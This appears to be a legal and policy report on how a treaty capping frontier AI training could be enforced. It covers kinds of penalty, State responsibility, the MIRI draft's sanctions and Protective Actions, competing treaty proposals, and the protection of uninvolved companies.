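# Enforcing an International Agreement on Frontier AI: Who May Be Penalised and What Limits Apply

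## The agreement, the actors and the kinds of penalty

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty in which States promise to limit the development of the most capable AI systems by their own agencies and by companies under their control. Enforcement covers who may impose a penalty when someone breaks that promise, who may be penalised, and how far the penalty may go. Little law has been made for AI, so governments would have to borrow from the law of State responsibility (the rules on when a State is responsible for a breach and how others may respond), sanctions practice, trade and investment disputes, and arms control. Most statements about how those rules would work for AI therefore rest on analogy rather than settled law.

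A company with its head office in one State might train a forbidden model in a data centre in another, on chips rented from a firm in a third. The firm rents the chips' remaining capacity to hospitals, banks and other AI companies. Other States would have to decide which of these actors they may penalise. The company trained the model, but it did not sign the treaty. The State where the data centre is located may have signed, but it did not train the model and perhaps did not know about the training. The firm that owns the chips sold computing time, as it does to its other customers, and may have had no way to see what the company was computing.

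### What governments and companies have promised so far

The commitments governments announced in 2026 fall well short of a treaty capping AI training. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that AI executives joined the G7 leaders at their table in Évian. Neither forum can penalise anyone. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training.

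Any such ceiling would depend first on the United States and China, which lead the field. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The presidents' summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but it did produce a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington expected the next exchange "by" November and Beijing expected it "in" November, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

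Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described broad aims for the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the sharing of good practice in testing advanced models and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Afterwards, Bessent reported a narrower result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters account). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Reuters account of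 the trip mentions no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the November exchange took the form expected in the September statements.

A spoken promise can bind a State if the State meant to bind itself, so the lack of a document does not rule out a binding agreement. But Bessent spoke of what "should" happen and did not claim that it was legally binding. Because the subject was military command, even a binding version would leave companies free to train what they like. The prospects for a stronger agreement are unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

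Companies have made promises of their own. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the Accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers of control: each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs.

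The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. Its wording is also weak. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says a government lawyer would strike the Accord's "believe" and "should" from any CFIUS agreement, which US law requires to be verifiable and enforceable. The writer's team negotiated such agreements at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

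CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and signatories set at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. These dates make a missed promise easier to spot, but the Accord still sets no penalty for one.

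A penalty might instead come under consumer protection law. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is already investigating several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A company that announced controls it did not have could conceivably face a deception claim. This use of consumer law is untested, and the penalty would come from the statute, with the Accord serving at most as evidence. The Accord is of little use to a foreign government in any case, because it is a promise between companies and their own government, and no other State can claim a breach of it.

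### What an agreement might forbid

No such treaty exists, so a concrete idea of one has to come from drafts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* describes a ban with several parts, each of which could be breached in a different way.

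The draft mainly targets training, which it measures in FLOP, the number of floating-point calculations a training run uses. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4. A State that accepted the limits would therefore give up training at a scale the industry passed years ago.

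A second rule would require chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) to move into monitored facilities. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Keeping an undeclared cluster would be a breach even if nobody trained anything on it.

Rough arithmetic shows why a drafter would want both rules. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common for training. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, sixteen chips need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and ten thousand rented chips need about three days. A small hidden cluster would therefore be slow to train a forbidden model, whereas a run on a large commercial cluster could finish before another State had completed its inquiries. Other States would then be too late to stop the training, but they could still press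 for the model to be deleted.

The draft would also restrict research, such as work on more efficient AI chips, training spread over many locations, and methods that sharply cut the computation needed for general-purpose systems. A person may breach these restrictions just by telling others how to do something, without using a data centre.

### The actors

The opening case has at least eight possible targets for a penalty. International law applies directly to the State, but penalties against the others normally have to be imposed under some country's national law.

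| Actor | Possible part in the breach | Usual route for a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| State | Ran the training itself or failed to stop it | International law |
| Developer | Designed and carried out the training | Law of its home State, of the State where the chips stand, or of any State where it has assets or customers |
| Parent company | Owns the developer, perhaps from another country | Company and sanctions law, often with a test of ownership or control |
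| Chip supplier | Sold the chips or the machines that make them | Export controls |
| Compute provider | Owns or runs the chips and rents them to others | Licences, export controls, sanctions |
| Tenant | Rents part of the provider's capacity | Sanctions, or the loss of service when a measure hits the provider |
| Researcher | Wrote the code or shared a restricted method | Criminal law, visa bans, personal sanctions |
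| Other developers in the same country | None | Measures against the whole country, such as a chip embargo |

One company can fill several of these roles. The developer in the opening case is also a tenant, as is the hospital whose records sit on the neighbouring servers, but the two differ in what they did and what they knew. An uninvolved party is a State, company or person that neither committed the breach nor knowingly helped it. An incidental effect is harm that a measure does to someone it is not directed at, as when the hospital loses its servers because a government shuts down the provider.

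Governments may target a firm because it is at fault or because targeting it is useful, and these can be different firms. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and that only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines used to fabricate them. An order to any of these firms could deprive a developer of hardware, even if the firm had sold its products lawfully and did not know how they would be used. The developer is at fault, but its money, staff and servers may be in places where the enforcing State has no power.

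### Five kinds of penalty

In ordinary usage, "sanction" covers nearly every penalty that a State or international body imposes. Lawyers need more precise terms because each kind of measure has its own justification and limits. The AI examples below are hypothetical, since no State has yet enforced a treaty cap on training.

*Retorsion* is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, so it needs no prior breach by the other State to justify it. For example, a Party (a State that has accepted the agreement's obligations) might refuse visas to AI engineers from a State that tolerated a forbidden run. Whether an act qualifies depends on what the two States have already promised each other. An embargo on chip exports may not qualify between members of the World Trade Organization, because they have undertaken not to restrict exports through quotas or licences. To be lawful, the embargo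 may need to fall under one of the exceptions to that rule, which include essential security.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally breach an obligation owed to another State, but which international law excuses, under strict conditions, because it aims to make that State comply with the law. Suppose that a bilateral treaty obliges one government to let chips through to another, and the second government breaks the AI agreement with a forbidden training run. The first might lawfully hold back the chips until the second shuts down the run. The excuse covers only measures against the responsible State, the one legally answerable for the breach. There must also be a breach of law, so if the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no legal force and one side ignores it, the other can respond only with retorsion.

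Officials use the word "countermeasures" more loosely, and in their statements it can mean retaliation of any sort. China's commerce ministry, for example, threatened "countermeasures" over new US chip controls in November, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

A *treaty penalty* is a consequence written into the agreement, which the Parties accepted when they joined. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, can restrict or suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a violation. An AI agreement might similarly allow its governing council to withdraw a Party's permission to operate large clusters. This kind of penalty cannot bind a non-party, because a non-party has not agreed to it.

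*Security Council sanctions* reach further because all UN members must carry them out. Under the UN Charter, the Council can order measures short of force if it finds a threat to the peace. If it treated a forbidden training run as such a threat, it could order every UN member, including those outside the AI agreement, to freeze the developer's assets and stop chip shipments to the host State. But such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, so in practice the Council cannot sanction a breach by either of them, or by a company that either wants to protect.

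Finally, a *domestic sanction* is a penalty that a State imposes under its own law on people, companies, goods or money within its reach. States usually do this by designation, which means placing a named company or person on a sanctions list. Mint reports that in November Bessent criticised the US Commerce Department for not adding the company Megaspeed International to a trade blacklist. In the opening case, a government could list the developer and forbid its own country's chip suppliers to deal with it. The government could then penalise a foreign cloud company for serving the developer. This would be a secondary sanction, which is a penalty on an outsider for dealing with someone already under sanctions.

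These terms overlap because "domestic sanction" describes the tool, while "retorsion" and "countermeasure" describe its status in international law. A government that freezes a foreign developer's bank account needs a domestic statute that allows it. If the freeze also breaks a promise to the developer's home State, the government needs a separate excuse under international law.

### How a treaty reaches a company

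A treaty binds the States that accept it. International law places a few duties directly on individuals, such as the prohibitions on genocide and war crimes, but it places no comparable duty on those who train AI models. The company in the opening case therefore does not break the treaty, even though it has done what the treaty was meant to prevent.

Drafters deal with this by having each State promise to refrain from the forbidden training and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. MIRI takes this approach. To keep the second promise, a State has to pass a law, assign an agency to apply it, and punish offenders. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids States to do, and to back the ban with criminal law.

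The opening case may involve two wrongs. The developer breaks the law of the country where the chips are located, if that country has a law against the run. The State breaks the treaty if it failed to exercise due diligence to prevent the run, or if the developer's conduct counts as the State's own under the rules of attribution. To take countermeasures, an outside government must establish the State's breach. It may be able to act against the developer without a treaty breach if it has a law of its own and leverage over the company, such as company money in its banks or the company's need for chips from that government's country.

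On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to Head Topics, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule is a precaution and does not punish a proven breach, but it still restricts what providers can buy and what tenants can rent. The United States imposed it without a treaty and without finding that any particular data centre had done anything wrong. Its effect on a provider depends partly on where the provider is headquartered.

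Other governments can respond with their own laws. On 30 November, US agencies warned American firms that recent Chinese rules may expose them to penalties for complying with US sanctions and export controls, according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that obey Chinese law need not worry. A compute provider that does business in both countries could have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

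## What draft agreements say about who may be penalised

A treaty could spare companies some of these clashes between national laws by settling in advance whom a government may penalise, and on what evidence. So far researchers and campaigners have written the drafts, and few drafts cover penalties in detail. The MIRI draft is the fullest of those compared here. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give its full text, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They offer it as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the details, so they leave some gaps for later drafters to fill.

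The draft provides for penalties at three levels. Each Party punishes researchers and organisations under its own law. An Executive Council can act against a Party that breaks the agreement. Any Party can also take Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action, to stop someone from building superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

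### Penalties under national law

Article IX requires each Party to have an agency that penalises people and organisations for restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate to the offence and heavy enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and prison. They also suggest that Parties explore whether a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence commits a crime against humanity. That would be a large change, because international law would then bind the researcher directly.

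Article VIII covers projects that cross borders. It forbids Parties to assist prohibited research, including by hosting it or providing controlled chips. In Scher and colleagues' example, which is close to the opening case, a company in one country employs someone in a second, who operates chips in a third. Each State must stop the part that happens in its own jurisdiction, so three governments might punish three different people for one project. The article does not make a helper's knowledge a condition, so national legislators would have to decide whether a compute provider commits an offence if it did not know what its customer was doing.

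### Complaints against a Party

Article XI deals with breaches by States. Any Party may raise a concern about another Party's compliance by notifying that Party, the Executive Council and the head of the agreement's technical body. The accused Party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to clarify the matter. If the answer does not settle the concern, the complaining Party can ask the Council for help and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council may also ask the technical body to collect documents and hold closed sessions with experts.

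If the Council finds a violation, it has four listed remedies, and the wording leaves room for others. It can:

- require more monitoring of the Party's AI activities, or new restrictions on them;
- require the Party to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that Parties take Protective Actions.

The order to give up hardware penalises a State, but a company may lose the chips, because private firms own most of them in many countries. Article XI does not specify whose chips the State must surrender. A government that had to surrender ten thousand chips could take them from the developer that broke the rules, or from a compute provider that had no part in the breach if its chips were easier to obtain.

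The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for a similar clarification. But the draft's deadlines are still longer than the roughly three days a large cluster needs to reach its training limit, so a run that began on the day of the complaint could end before the explanation was due. The Council's finding has no deadline. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for Parties to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions, but they accept that no agreement can hold back a State that believes its security is at stake.

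### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out what members may do together about a violation. Every member has a vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the Convention's main decision-making body. The Conference may suspend a member's rights if the member misses a deadline set by the Executive Council. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's rights to vote and to stand for election to the Executive Council. If forbidden activities could seriously damage the Convention's object and purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, to all members. In especially grave cases, it brings the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

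Scher and colleagues say the Executive Council has the power to recommend sanctions, but the Convention gives that power to the Conference. The difference would matter in an AI agreement because a conference of all members can act against a powerful State even if that State objects. The Convention's Conference needs a two-thirds majority when it cannot reach consensus, and no member has a veto.

The Convention's remedies also begin with the State. Suspending a State's vote reduces its government's influence but does not penalise its companies. Sanctions do affect companies, but the Convention requires collective measures to conform with international law, so a recommendation to impose sanctions does not release a member from its other treaties. If an AI agreement copied this wording, a Party that joined a recommended chip embargo would still need a justification for any trade commitment it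 broke. Article XI of the MIRI draft has no such wording, so it is unclear whether a Party could treat the Council's call for sanctions as permission to break its other commitments.

### Protective Actions

Article XI applies only between Parties, but Article XII applies to any "State or other actor", which includes States that have not joined, companies and perhaps individuals. A Party may act on credible evidence that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The measures listed include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The draft justifies them as self-defence under the UN Charter, but whether self-defence permits force before an attack is contested.

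A Party may sabotage a suspected data centre without anyone's prior approval, even though it needs the consensus of the Executive Council to inspect the same one. For sabotage, it needs only credible evidence, which the draft does not define, and its own judgement that it has met the other conditions.

Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The acting State would then have to show the size of the training run and the lack of authorisation, but not the developer's aim. The technical body can exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a laboratory that trained a very large weather model without asking for an exemption could fall under this presumption. It is unclear whether a developer that failed to apply could rebut the presumption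 afterwards.

Article XII sets these limits on the acting Party:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate to the aim of preventing the forbidden activity.
- It should be a last resort. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, other approaches come first, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The Party must minimise collateral harm, including harm to civilians and essential services, "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
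- It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a government.
- It must issue a public statement, at the start or as soon as security permits. The statement explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets targeted, gives the conditions for ending the action, and commits the Party to stop once they hold.
- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips or other assets involved, or when the acting Party itself decides that the threat is over.
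- The Executive Council reviews every action for compliance with these rules.

In return, the other Parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. The ban on seizing territory is clear, and the public statement would give outsiders something to check the action against. The last-resort rule is weaker because it has an exception for time-sensitive situations. If a forbidden run can finish in three days, a State could describe almost any large run as time-sensitive and skip the sanctions. The duty to minimise collateral harm does not apply where the mission requires such harm, and the acting State decides what the mission requires. The law of armed conflict already sets a stricter rule for military strikes, forbidding an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared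 with the military advantage. That rule might not cover a cyber operation outside an armed conflict, in which case the people affected would depend more heavily on the draft's wording.

### What the draft leaves open for uninvolved parties

Article II defines twenty terms but does not define "uninvolved developer" or set any test of knowledge or fault. The draft's closest protection for such a developer is the requirement that Protective Actions be properly targeted, which the Council applies in its review. Other definitions broaden what may be targeted. "AI hardware" includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, so the cooling plant that serves both the developer and the hospital in the opening case is a permitted target.

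The draft's public statement, duty to limit collateral harm and duty to stop apply to Protective Actions, but not to the sanctions it lists as steps to try first (trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans). A Party could stop all chip sales to a country because of one company's training run, and Article XII would not protect the country's other developers, even though an embargo might harm them more than a precise act of sabotage against that company.

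Neither article provides for compensation. The commentary mentions it only when discussing the plan to move chips into monitored facilities, where the US Constitution would require the government to pay for property it takes. If a Party destroys the wrong data centre, the Council can use the remedies in Article XI, such as sanctions or extra monitoring. These might punish the Party, but they do not compensate the owner or the tenants. Some owners or tenants might have a claim under national law or general international law, but only if a court had jurisdiction.

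A company cannot complain to the Council because only a Party can. The hospital would need its own government to complain on its behalf, and a government outside the agreement has no right to do so.

Any complaint would then go to the Executive Council, which begins with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions. The draft does not exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct. A finding that someone broke the agreement is probably a proactive decision, although the text does not settle this. If it is, either country could block a finding against itself, but smaller Parties could not. For example, if the United States disabled a cluster in a third country and China considered the attack disproportionate, there would be no finding, and so no remedy, unless the United States agreed.

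Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the agreement can respond faster if few States have to agree, and that powerful countries will join only if membership serves their interests. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a larger council. It has fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. With everyone present, eight votes could carry a finding against the United States or China. That would be fairer to countries left off the small council, but either country might refuse to join on those terms.

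### Other proposals

One proposal would let middle powers, States that could not win a race to superintelligence themselves, start an agreement without the United States or China. The agreement would take effect once its members made up at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If anyone outside the verification system crossed an agreed red line, all members would respond together, starting with tighter export controls and escalating through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Acting together would force the target to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

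The import restrictions would not require a breach of the agreement. A cloud company in a non-member State could lose foreign customers because its government had not signed, even if the company kept to every limit in the agreement. Full isolation would also affect hospitals and banks. The proposal relies on this pressure to make staying outside so damaging that even a superpower would join. Uninvolved companies would know the penalties in advance but could do little to avoid them except lobby their government or move.

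*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a related plan by Robert Trager and colleagues. An international body would certify States that meet its standards, and certified States would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A company's treatment would also depend on its government under this plan.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty, would regulate individual models. Public safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold during development. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member States would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. The proposal lists no sanctions against a State that ignores an institute's finding.

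A pause of this kind affects fewer bystanders than an embargo because other developers can continue working, but it does not depend on wrongdoing, so it could stop a developer that had followed every rule. The standard of proof also needs to be clarified. One sentence requires the institute to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer, but the next says that States act if the institute determines that the risk is unacceptable. A model with inconclusive test results would meet neither condition.

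*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. A business could therefore break the national law implementing the treaty just by using a forbidden model. Parties must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, but its main articles name no penalties. A Party that suspects an individual or group of developing or using highly dangerous AI must report them to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. Parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

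Miotti's proposal would also require each State to prepare and test an emergency plan for halting dangerous development or the spread of a dangerous model. One suggested step is to cut off access to a model through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach it. This could be done quickly and without violence, but every customer would lose the service at once, including those with no connection to the danger.

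The table compares these proposals with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the only treaty in it that is in force.

| Text | Who may face a penalty | Who imposes it | Proof required | Protection for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article XI | A Party, and indirectly its companies | Executive Council, with Parties applying any sanctions | Council finding of a violation | None specified |
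| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Any State "or other actor", Party or not | Any Party | Credible evidence of current or imminent activity | Duty to limit collateral harm where practical; later Council review |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | A member State | Conference of all members, which can suspend rights and recommend sanctions | Failure to correct a problem, or activity that may seriously damage the treaty's purpose | Collective measures must conform with international law |
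| Middle-power coalition | Actors outside the verification system; companies in non-member States through trade limits | All members together | Crossing of an agreed red line; none for the basic trade limits | Advance notice of each step |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developer of a model above the threshold | States, after a safety institute's assessment | Unacceptable risk, with the burden of proof unclear | The pause covers only the risky model |
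| Miotti | People and organisations that national law covers | Each Party; possibly the Security Council | Suspicion for a report; national law for a penalty | Left to national law |

### Whether an agreement needs strong penalties

These proposals differ partly because their authors disagree about how much pressure States would need. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that States might need very little. It starts from two assumptions that people often use to justify a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, a race is dangerous even for the leading State, because rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled the system could overthrow the country's own political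 order.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that States face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. On the reading that fits this definition, their payoff table gives each State 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a State would need little trust in the other State to justify holding back. Let *p* be the probability that the other State holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Even very imperfect verification could provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman therefore suggest that once leaders understand the danger, the threat of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

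The result depends heavily on how much a government values racing while the other side holds back. If it valued that outcome at 12 points, racing would be better whatever the other side did. A penalty would have to take more than 2 points from the racer to make holding back the better response to a rival that held back. Leaders who expect to control superintelligence safely, and to use it without provoking a war, may well value racing alone that highly.

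Scher and colleagues want deterrence to work even on governments that wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed. Despite their different conclusions, both expect fear of attack to restrain States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave the threat of attack unstated, as similar agreements often do. They include it in the text because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and because a written clause lets them add limits on misuse.

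Fear of war seems a poor deterrent to smaller breaches. A hidden cluster of twenty chips, or a training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, would not give anyone a decisive military advantage, and a threat to bomb it would be hard to believe. An agreement with low limits would probably need modest penalties for these breaches even if Katzke and Futerman are right about superintelligence. Their model also treats States as the only actors. A company may gain from a forbidden run while its country bears the risk, so governments that wanted to comply would still have to punish their own developers.

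Some evidence suggests that enforcement makes treaties more effective. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. An AI agreement would be closer to arms control, so the finding supports penalties only by analogy. Sanctions have a mixed record in arms control, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

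The largest powers may be hard to penalise, whatever an agreement's terms. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a pessimistic case in which NATO members and China sign an agreement but cannot halt one another's AI development. The great powers would then care little about material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth most if States with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

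In the more hopeful proposal in the literature Finke reviews, signatories would hold hardware keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop a rival's development by withholding its key. This would give even a great power a reason to comply, without an airstrike or an embargo. But it might do little to protect bystanders. Unless engineers could make the keys selective, withholding one would stop all other users' work on the affected chips along with the forbidden training run.

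## When a State answers for a developer's breach

A government may need to show that another State broke the agreement before it withholds a hardware key or stops a promised chip shipment over a forbidden training run. It could show either that the developer's conduct counts as that State's own or that the State failed to prevent the run. The failure to prevent it will often be easier to prove, because many leading developers are private companies that decide for themselves what to train.

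The rules for attributing conduct to a State are set out in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances in which courts, tribunals and similar bodies had referred to them by January 2010. Using them against an AI developer's State would be an extension that no international court has tested.

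### Conduct that counts as the State's own

A State does not normally answer for what its citizens and companies do. The Commission gives two reasons: responsibility should follow from the acts of government, and people who act on their own account are autonomous. Four exceptions matter most for AI developers:

- *Article 4* covers organs of the State, such as ministries, armies and courts. Provincial and local bodies count too, and an organ's conduct remains the State's even when it is commercial.
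- *Article 5* covers bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they exercise it. If a railway company has police powers, for example, the State answers for its policing but not for its ticket sales.
- *Article 8* covers people and groups that in fact act on a State's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- *Article 11* covers conduct that a State later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

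Under Article 7, a State also answers for organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders. If an army laboratory disobeyed the defence minister's instructions by training a model above the treaty limit, the State would still be responsible.

The usual example of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it did treat the continued occupation as such, because Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it. By analogy, a State has probably not adopted a training run if a minister merely congratulates the developer on a forbidden model. A government that takes over the model and refuses to delete it comes closer to adopting the run, and may also breach any separate ban on possessing such models.

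### How much control is enough

Article 8 raises the hardest questions for companies. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, who applies it to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. On his reading, a complaining government would need to prove only one. Instructions are the simplest standard to understand, though a government may have kept its instructions secret. Most of the case law concerns control.

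In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed and supplied. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to attribute all the rebels' conduct to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The International Law Commission follows this approach. It requires that the State directed or controlled the specific operation and that the conduct was an integral part of that operation.

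The appeals chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). It held that a State is responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of the group. A State has such control if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activities, as well as financing or equipping it, even if it does not order each act. For individuals and unorganised groups, the chamber still required specific instructions or later public approval.

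In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of State responsibility because it would make States answer for conduct too remote from their own. The Court instead applied the effective control test and did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. It left open a broader basis for attribution, which treats a group's conduct as that of a State organ if the group depends on the State so completely that it is merely the State's instrument.

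*Tadić* seems to offer a complaining government only weak support. The government might draw an analogy because a large AI company has managers, plans and a chain of command, but the case concerned armed groups and the International Court of Justice has rejected its test. Investment law offers slightly more support. According to Lexology, investment tribunals often examine ownership, financing and managerial influence, and the tribunal in *Bayindir v Pakistan* suggested that the level of control required may differ from that in armed conflict cases. But the tribunal in the later *Oschadbank v Russia* case did not need a lower threshold to reach its decision.

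### Public money and government contracts

A science ministry might pay most of a laboratory's costs. If the laboratory is part of the ministry, it is an organ of the State, and the State answers for its training runs even if national law treats it as a separate legal entity. If it is a university institute or a grant-funded company, the funding alone does not make the State responsible. Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* similarly concludes that ownership and general control are not enough to make a State responsible for the acts of a State-owned enterprise. A complaining government would need evidence that the ministry ordered the run in question or that the laboratory had no real independence.

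Article 5 would rarely make a State responsible for a developer's breach, because it covers a company's conduct only when the company is exercising governmental authority. If a government authorised a laboratory to test and license other developers' models, the State would answer for an improper licensing decision. The laboratory's training of its own models would remain outside the article, just as ticket sales do for a railway company that has been given police powers.

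Whether a State answers for a breach by a private laboratory with government contracts depends on what the government ordered. A contract to use an existing model is not an instruction to train another. An order for a model that both sides know will need more than 10²⁴ FLOP probably is an instruction to train it, even though a private company does the work. A contract might also specify a capability, such as finding flaws in military software, and leave the method to the company. The decision to exceed the limit then looks like the company's own if a smaller model would have been good enough, but the contract looks more like an instruction if the government knew that only a forbidden run could produce the capability.

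### The duty to prevent

A State can be responsible even if none of the developer's conduct counts as its own. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, although the massacre was not its act. Serbia had influence over the killers and knew of a serious risk, but did nothing to stop them.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. A State may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another State's rights. Control of territory does not by itself prove that a State knew what happened there, but a foreign government that cannot collect evidence there may rely more freely on inference.

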